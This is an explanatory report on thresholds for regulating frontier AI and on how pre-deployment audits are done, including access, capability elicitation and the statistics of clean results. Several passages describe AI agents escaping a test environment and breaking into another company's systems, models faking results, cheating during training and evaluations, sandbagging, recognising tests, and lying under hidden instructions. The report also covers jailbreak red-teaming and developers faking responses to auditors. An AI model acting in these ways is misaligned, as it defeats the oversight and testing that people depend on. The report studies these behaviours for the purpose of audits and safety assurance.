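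The developer usually supplies the user count and can influence it by choosing how to define a user. For example, one business account may serve a single accountant or an app with a million customers. Nobody has a reliable count for open-weight models, because people can copy the files and run them privately.

User numbers are also a poor guide to the worst misuse, since a single hacking group can attack a hospital. And a new model has no users before its release, when the audit would have to take place. A regulator could forecast user numbers from the audience of the developer's existing products, but the rule would then depend more on the company than on the model.

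### Company revenue and research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour rules that apply to companies. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. A company knows its budget before it trains a model, and regulators can check its accounts. The leading companies also change less often than their models, so legislators would not have to revise the rule as often.

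They also argue that it is increasingly hard to say what counts as a single model, because developers fine-tune old models, combine them and add new software. A system might run hundreds of small models in parallel, each below any threshold for individual models. Under a company rule, a developer would report regularly on the dangerous capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or using. Between regular reports, it would also report major decisions, whether or not it called them new model releases.

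A company rule makes it easier to decide which companies to supervise, but something must still trigger an audit before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require the extra reports for decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial additional risk of severe harm. At first, the developer would judge capability. The rule therefore only partly removes the circularity. The developer cannot escape supervision by failing to test, but it can still misjudge which decisions matter.

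A company could try to stay below a spending line by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such attempts would be obvious. Accounting rules would also need care. If safety testing counted towards the $1 billion, for example, a company just below the line could stay there by testing less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes standards intended to reduce gaming without discouraging developers from managing risks.

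Revenue is even easier to check than research spending, but it is a weaker guide to what a company is building. A new laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell would be above the spending line but have no revenue. SB 53 combines revenue with compute. Developers above its compute line have some duties whatever their income, but the strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the revenue line at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it in response to opponents' concerns.

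Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that company-based rules could miss dangerous models if powerful capabilities spread widely. Smaller firms might then build models that are well behind the frontier but could still help someone make a biological weapon. They have no "very good answer" for how to regulate those firms, but they recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They think the biggest developers would still need rules of their own.

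### Four models under the rules

Consider four invented models, all with some ability that would justify an audit:

- A **large frontier model** took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer has $10 billion in revenue, spends $8 billion a year on AI research and has 200 million users.
- A **distilled model** learned from the large model's answers and is about eight months behind it. A start-up with $20 million in revenue trained it with 5 × 10^24 operations and published the weights.
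- A **biology model** designs viral proteins but cannot hold a conversation. A small company trained it with 10^24 operations for a few hundred laboratories.
- An **unreleased model** is slightly better than the large model and took about as much compute. The same developer uses it only internally.

The table applies each rule on its own, without the exceptions that a real law might add.

| Rule | Large frontier model | Distilled model | Biology model | Unreleased model |
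|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 or 10^26 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Dangerous capability | Covered if tested | Covered if tested | Covered if tested | Covered if tested |
| Unacceptable risk | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate |
| Less than a year behind the best | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered, if the developer shares its results |
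| More than 10,000 business users | Covered | Hard to count | Missed | Missed |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |

Any rule can identify the large model. Only the rule based on users misses the unreleased model, but if the law applied only on release, that model would be exempt under the other rules too.

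The distilled model is harder to deal with because its developer is small and the model was cheap to train. New York's RAISE Act no longer helps. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the March 2026 amendments removed the act's provision on distilled models. The federal framework would also miss the model because it reportedly excludes open models. The one-year rule covers it, and once the weights are public, anyone with the right hardware can run general tests on it cheaply. The results could alert a regulator, but only after release.

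Only a capability or risk rule can cover the biology model, and only if someone thinks to test it. Brundage and colleagues suggest one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers, any of which would trigger an audit. A regulator could combine a spending threshold for large companies with a biology test for any model trained mainly on biological data. This would cover three of the four models before release. The distilled model would be covered only if its developer had to run a few standard tests before publishing the weights.

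### Who should move the line

Any of these lines will become outdated. Legislatures have the most democratic authority to change them, but tend to be slow. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the state. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes the yearly review as a response to scope creep as more developers cross the line.

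A specialised agency can act faster, but it needs an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the federal standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes having federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, act as independent assessors while government agencies keep the final decision. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear the framework could entrench closed models with the government's approval. According to one source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it.

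Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the American testing body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly in consultation with industry. This seems more practical than asking legislators to choose test scores. The agency could keep its test questions secret, so that nobody can train a model on them, and still publish the abilities it tests for and its reasons for each change to the definition. Developers would know roughly what to expect, and outsiders could object to changes made for no good reason.

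### Covering too many models or too few

No line will be exactly right. If it is too low, harmless models need audits, small companies may give up on products, and regulators have less time for the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues add that a sudden increase in audits could encourage auditors to rush their work and do it badly. If the line is too high, a dangerous model reaches the public without an audit. Political pressure will probably push the line upwards, because companies complain about unnecessary audits straight away, while a missed model may go unnoticed until it causes harm.

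Where to draw the line depends partly on what happens to models above it. If examining a dangerous model before release would prevent $1 billion of harm on average, a $5 million audit is worthwhile for any model with more than a 1-in-200 chance of being dangerous. A $50,000 screening test that led to the same protection would be worthwhile for any model with more than about a 1-in-20,000 chance, ignoring the cost of the follow-up audit. Screening should therefore cover many more models than full audits do. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, so that a low line would do less damage to companies whose models are plainly harmless.

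## How a pre-deployment audit is carried out

Once a model meets the criteria for an audit, the auditor has to turn a general concern, such as that the model could help with biological weapons, into questions they can answer using tests and documents. The work has nine steps. Auditors often do several at once and return to an earlier one when they find something unexpected.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
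|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms | Threat scenarios, past incidents, the developer's safety framework | A list of risks to examine and of risks left out |
| Agree criteria | The developer's claims, standards, laws | Questions and cutoffs, fixed before testing |
| Obtain access | A contract, accounts, documents, staff time | A version of the model and records the auditor can use |
| Elicit capabilities | Test tasks, tools, computing power | An estimate of the model's best performance |
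| Measure help to people | Participants, a realistic task, a comparison without the model | How much more people achieve with the model |
| Attack the safeguards | The finished product and skilled attackers | Ways round the safeguards and the effort each took |
| Test tendencies | Simulated situations where the model could misbehave | How often it does so, and when |
| Examine the company | Policies, logs, internal data, interviews | A judgement on security and decision-making |
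| Report | Findings and the developer's corrections | Conclusions, with their scope and limits |

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, went through most of these steps. Several organisations shared the work, so the process was closer to a set of partial examinations than to a single audit. METR (2026) evaluated how well the model could do AI research and published a summary on the day of release. Anthropic ran the biology exercise and many of the behavioural tests itself. Its system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a model, also has a section on testing by AISI, the British institute.

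### Choosing the harms and agreeing criteria

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security failures (such as theft of the model), and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 was much narrower and concerned AI research and development. The worry there is that a model able to do this work unaided could speed up AI progress beyond anyone's ability to keep it safe.

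An audit can cover a single risk, as long as readers don't mistake it for an audit of the whole model. METR guarded against this mistake in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a weaker Anthropic model. METR (2026) set out to assess two claims: that using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR also said it had not checked whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or had particular alignment properties.

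"Dramatically" is hard to test. Unless the auditor and the developer agree on what would count before they see the results, either can adjust the meaning afterwards. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each model and then decides largely by feel whether it has crossed a threshold, but thinks most of these decisions turn out well. METR questioned one such decision, about models from July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other internal data. If two well-informed parties can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the criterion probably leaves too much to judgement.

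Criteria can also be too rigid. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's choices, and to be able to change the scope when problems emerge. They also want the criteria protected against gaming. An auditor could meet most of these demands by fixing the questions and cutoffs in advance, keeping the test items secret and recording the reason for every later change.

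### Obtaining access

With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, like a customer using an API. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer when processing text. Grey-box access lies between the two. For example, the auditor might see the probability the model assigned to each word of its reply, but not the weights or activations.

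An auditor has to negotiate more than the depth of access. SecureBio could measure the biological knowledge of GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI supplied versions with the biology safeguards off, and it did not need to look inside the model. An auditor may also need training records, accounts of how the company uses its computing power, and time with staff.

For Mythos 5.2, METR had API access, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic had given it somewhat similar terms for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. For that audit, METR had ten business days of API access with the model's written reasoning visible, and it received scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 and other Anthropic models (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days for Opus 5.5.

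Two working weeks is a short time to learn what a new model can do, and the model may change afterwards. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release, and are about a snapshot that METR elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early". An auditor who tests a pre-release snapshot needs to know what the developer changed later and to repeat at least a few tests on the final version.

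Developers resist giving auditors deeper access because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. The worry is reasonable, since outsiders with only API access have extracted training data from models and trained imitations of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on company premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise documents that the company will not hand over. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

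Access can be very limited even when the stakes are obvious. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this case as evidence that auditors' powers remain unsettled.

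### What more access buys

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with shallow access can compensate by asking the model more questions (data) or by using a larger tool to analyse the answers (compute). Their tool was a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can obtain from the model as input and outputs a classification, such as "this reply is a lie". They varied access, data and compute separately for three tasks, and ran each combination 64 times.

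| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe | Can data or compute replace access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Largely |
| Detect manipulated responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | No |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Partly, depending on the model |

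The classifiers in the first two tasks were simple programs that sort cases into two classes on the basis of five inputs. The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a hiring model recommends 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends on the model's outputs, so an auditor who can make enough queries has little need to examine its internals.

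In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues picked the closest input that led to the opposite prediction with similar confidence, so the false response looked plausible. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

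Probes given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of how much data or compute they had. Adding the model's raw numerical score raised the probes' average score by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the calculation) nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model. An auditor who suspects a developer of swapping responses therefore cannot rely on more API calls alone.

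The lie-detection task used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each conversation, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right.

Probes without access to hidden layers scored 0.90 on average when trained on 3,000 conversations. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 after training on only 100 conversations and 0.98 after training on 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing one layer and keeping the rest of the model's internals private. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Scores from the text alone differed widely between models,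 at 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. For Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies where a model picks a different answer from its usual one under pressure from a harmful request, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. More data tended to make this problem worse, as did more access for some lies, possibly because the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie.

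Two of the three tasks in these experiments used toy models, none measured a dangerous capability, and the deepest access was to the hidden layers, not the weights or training data. Deeper access may matter more when auditors don't know what they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which researchers had trained a model with a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, but a team with only API access did not. Still, the results are a good argument against requiring the same access for every audit. Full white-box access would be excessive for measuring a fairness gap, and a legal right to API access would be of little use if the developer faked the responses.

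### Eliciting capabilities

Testers measure a model's capabilities by giving it tasks with checkable results and trying to get the best performance they can. METR's main task for Mythos 5.2 was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Based on this task and information from Anthropic, METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

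Weak testing can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail, but someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20). An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked needs only one success. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or by counting a refusal as an inability.

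Conversely, a model may be too capable for the test to find its limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish a limit. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends and on information that Anthropic supplied.

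By September, the balance had shifted further toward information from the company. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark scores and answers, along with background information on earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. This was sensible given the limited time and the shortage of hard tasks, but as models become too capable for outside tests to measure, an auditor's conclusion depends more on trusting what the company reports.

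Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately also helps. Anthropic used five cyber tests on Claude Opus 5 in July, alongside AISI's cyber ranges. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws in software, but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. An average score would have hidden this difference, which matters a great deal to a defender deciding how urgently to fix a known flaw.

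### Measuring help with a dangerous task

Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a safer task that requires similar skills.

The cleanest design assigns people at random to work with or without the model, but it needs many people. Suppose each group has 40 people, and 25% succeed with the model and 10% without it. The apparent uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. In the earlier example of a risk threshold, the regulator would accept an increase of at most two points in an attacker's chance of success. Reducing the margin of error to two points would take roughly 2,700 people in each group.

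Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.2 include estimates instead of a direct comparison. Anthropic asked participants whether they could have done the work without the model, and graders how long it would have taken. Besides the bacteriophage problem described earlier, there was one on rare earths, and 14 of its 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. People are not very good at judging what they would have managed in other circumstances, so these answers are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group would be.

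A team of phage experts submitted the highest-rated report, so the model may be most useful to people who already know the field. Teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's limits. An attacker with better software might get more out of the model than the participants did.

### Attacking the safeguards

Testers assess how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, prompts or techniques that make the model answer requests it should refuse. The most valuable find is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any request.

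The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a test of this kind from June. Fable 5 uses separate AI classifiers to catch dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. It passes these requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. External testers failed to find a universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, and Fable 5 did not succeed in any test of offensive hacking. More than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch to Opus 4.8.

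An attacker with one goal does not need a universal method, so an audit should also report how much effort it takes to get a single harmful answer. It should test each layer of safeguards separately, because working filters can hide the fact that the model rarely refuses, as they did with the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results apply only to the safeguards that the testers attacked. Anthropic removed most of Fable 5's biology blocks two months after its release, so anyone relying on the June test for biology would have needed a new one.

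Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is public and has stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic approves. An auditor can measure the model's capabilities once, then try to break the safeguards on Fable 5.2. For Mythos 5.2, the auditor also needs to check how Anthropic decides which organisations may use it, because a criminal who can pass as a biomedical laboratory doesn't need a jailbreak.

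### Testing behavioural tendencies

Behavioural tests examine what a model does when it has a chance to misbehave. For example, testers may give an agent a task it cannot complete honestly and see whether it admits this or fakes a result. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 covers impossible tasks, cheating during training, honesty and escapes from a sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the model). The tests produce a rate of bad behaviour, ideally a separate one for each kind of situation, because an average over many easy cases can hide a serious problem in a few hard ones.

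These tests can fail, mainly because the model may recognise them. Anthropic checked for this in its automated behavioural audit, using white-box tools. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in each transcript, and a judge model rated the signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. It objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, an auditor cannot tell whether to adjust the measured rate of misbehaviour slightly or discard it.

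### Examining the company

Auditors have to look beyond the model to learn whether a thief could copy its weights or whether managers might ignore a bad test result. They can read logs of who has had access to the weights and trace a past safety decision from the first test result to the release. Written policies are easier to obtain, but they show only what the company intended to do. Interviews help show what it actually did, if the auditor rather than the company chooses whom to interview.

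Between August and October 2026, METR carried out a company-level examination of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had staff equal to about two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The examination took roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, whereas METR's evaluations of single models had covered the same subject with two weeks of API access.

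METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Even if the two sides had agreed in advance that a doubling would count as "dramatic", this evidence would not have settled whether the speed-up qualified.

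The internal data were still useful. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration, which no test of a finished model could have shown. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of that acceleration. But METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and its review did not cover the company's security.

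### Reporting the findings

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board, senior managers and in some cases regulators would receive the full text, and the public would receive a summary or a redacted version. Companies would have a formal opportunity to correct factual errors but could not influence the conclusions. Each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true.

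For Mythos 5.2, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR also directed readers to its later company-level assessment, which drew on much more internal information. In that assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, although they cannot check the reasoning themselves.

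### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to help readers distinguish between audits that reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. A level rates how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the model is, so an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level, can still uncover a grave danger.

| Level | What the findings rest on | Feasible now? | Recommended for |
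|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | Yes, as the best current practice | Frontier AI in general, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-level risks | Within reach, as a near-term goal | The developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | No | Early pilots at the leading companies |
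| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | No | Pilots, after those for AAL-3 |

Even AAL-1, the lowest level, is a demanding baseline. If it represents the best current auditing practice, applying it to all frontier AI would require every developer to accept auditing that only some accept today.

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 probably belongs at AAL-1, since it covered one model and relied partly on Anthropic's answers. The eleven-week assessment had several features of AAL-2, including using internal data and looking at the company as a whole, but it covered only one of many risks. A full AAL-2 audit would need comparable work on security, misuse and the company's safety decisions.

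The experiment with manipulated responses helps explain why AAL-4 is so far off. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell whether a developer has swapped them, and one who sees the internals must still establish that they are genuine. The auditor would then have to confirm that the model examined is the one the company sells, and that the company has disclosed any more dangerous model it has. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research on how to do this.

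## What a clean audit result does and does not show

If an auditor completes all nine steps and finds nothing wrong, how much this means depends on how likely the auditor was to find a problem if there was one. A successful break-in to a test network shows that a model is capable of it, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with those prompts, tools and time limits. Someone else may be able to get better performance from it.

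Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling the results of medical studies, warns that finding no cases of a suspected harm does not show that a treatment does not cause it. The guide recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

An auditor should read the record of a successful run before counting it, because AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But once the auditor has confirmed and repeated a success, later failures do not show that the system lacks the capability.

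### What an audit can establish

An audit can establish that a model has a capability. It can also establish whether a specific claim by the company is accurate and whether the company followed a written policy. If the company says that only 40 employees can copy a model's weights, an auditor can count the names in the access records. If a policy requires a test before staff use the model, the auditor can compare the date of the test with the date when staff began using it.

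These findings do not show that the model is safe. A company can follow a weak policy perfectly, and a true claim about who has access to the weights is not evidence of how well the model can hack. It is much harder to establish a negative, such as that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that nobody will get past its safeguards.

### Counting clean trials

For failures that happen at random, statistics can show how much a clean result rules out. If a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

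(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the true failure rate may be zero, but it could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of the institute's long tests of AI agents at around $10 a run, so 3 million of them would cost about $30 million.

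Drug safety researchers use the same rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study that aimed to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that gives no harmful answers to them could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get a perfect result 59% of the time.

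Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that such benchmarks are close to worthless, because they work well for common failures. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. At 1%, the auditor would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing none favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, seeing no failures favours the lower one by only 1.3 to 1. Clean results are therefore poor evidence about rare disasters, which are the main reason for auditing frontier models.

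### Trials that differ from real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Neither is usually true. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts in families of ten are equivalent to about 526 independent ones, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to roughly 0.57%. With families of 25, the limit rises to about 1%.

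The problem is worse with skilled attackers who adapt each message to the last reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred such messages has run only one trial. A second trial would require a different person or an independent attempt.

Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This does not show that the tests are bad, since the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But without evidence that test prompts resemble real ones, a clean result on the test prompts puts no limit on how often a system could fail on the real ones.

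Even with representative prompts, a small test can miss failures that appear in wide use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these failures without running millions of tests. They measured the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each query, rather than only recording whether it gave one. A model that refuses a query almost every time may still have a small chance of responding with instructions for making a poison. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probabilities in a set of queries rise fairly regularly as the set grows.

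The researchers extended this pattern to much larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. An auditor could use this method to learn more from the same number of prompts. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for a catastrophic risk, and the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. It also does not cover attackers who learn from each attempt.

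The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates that number under three definitions by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. The broadest definition counts gibberish as failure, which made up 6.1% of answers from the model GPT-OSS and almost none from the model Gemma. An auditor's choice of definition could therefore change which model looks safer.

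### How much a pass should change a probability

A dangerous capability is different from a random failure because the model either has it or does not, and the question is whether the test would find it. Suppose that before the audit there is a 10% chance that a model has the capability. The test detects it 70% of the time when it is present, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. If the model passes, the chance that it has the capability anyway is:

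(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.03 ÷ 0.885 ≈ 3.4%

The numerator is the chance that the capability is present and the test misses it. The denominator is the total chance of a pass. With a test that detects the capability only 20% of the time, a pass hardly changes the original estimate:

| Detection rate | Chance the capability is present after a pass | Chance it is present after an alarm |
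|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |

An alarm here is far from conclusive, because dangerous models are rare and 5% of safe ones set it off. But auditors can investigate an alarm by trying to reproduce the result and reading the records. If these checks cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, an alarm that they confirm means a 99% chance that the capability is present. A pass is harder to investigate because there is no particular result to look into.

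Whether a 3.4% chance is low enough for release depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one needlessly. On these numbers, a pass on the better test justifies release only if the first mistake is less than about 28 times as bad as the second. For the weaker test, the limit is about 11 times. Many people would say that helping someone make a biological weapon is thousands of times worse than a delay. If they are right, neither test is enough by itself.

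The example also depends heavily on the detection rate, which auditors rarely know. Kaur recommends measuring it on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If testers find the capability in 14 of 20 independent attempts on that model, their detection rate is around 70%. Kaur writes that companies routinely build suitable models but almost never report the rate. A rate measured this way could be too high for a new model that underperforms on purpose.

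### Tests that stop too early

A common reason for a low detection rate is that testers stop the model too soon. Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task to keep costs down and make results comparable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested what these limits were hiding by raising them on seven benchmarks, with up to 12 models and five attempts at each task. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, each attempt could use 5 million to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual amount. The software summarised earlier work when the model's memory filled up, and the model could submit many answers.

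Performance in hacking, advanced mathematics and some other fields kept improving well past the usual token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete with 80% reliability those of AISI's own cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could do the same for tasks that would take about 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

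An attacker could easily afford budgets this large. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the most expensive run cost less than $60. Smaller increases can matter too. On *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test that uses real software flaws, raising the budget from $5 to $10 per task increased Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 11.0% to 19.2%.

More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. Hacking is therefore one of the fields where a small budget is most misleading. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a limit that was adequate last year may now miss much more of what a model can do.

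An auditor can partly address this problem by plotting the score against the budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound on the model's ability. If it has levelled off, a failure is better evidence that the model can't do the task, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a poor set-up can also cause a plateau. In many of their tests, the model was told whether each answer was correct and could try again. Someone breaking into a network gets similar feedback, so a test that withholds it may make the attacker's task look harder than it is.

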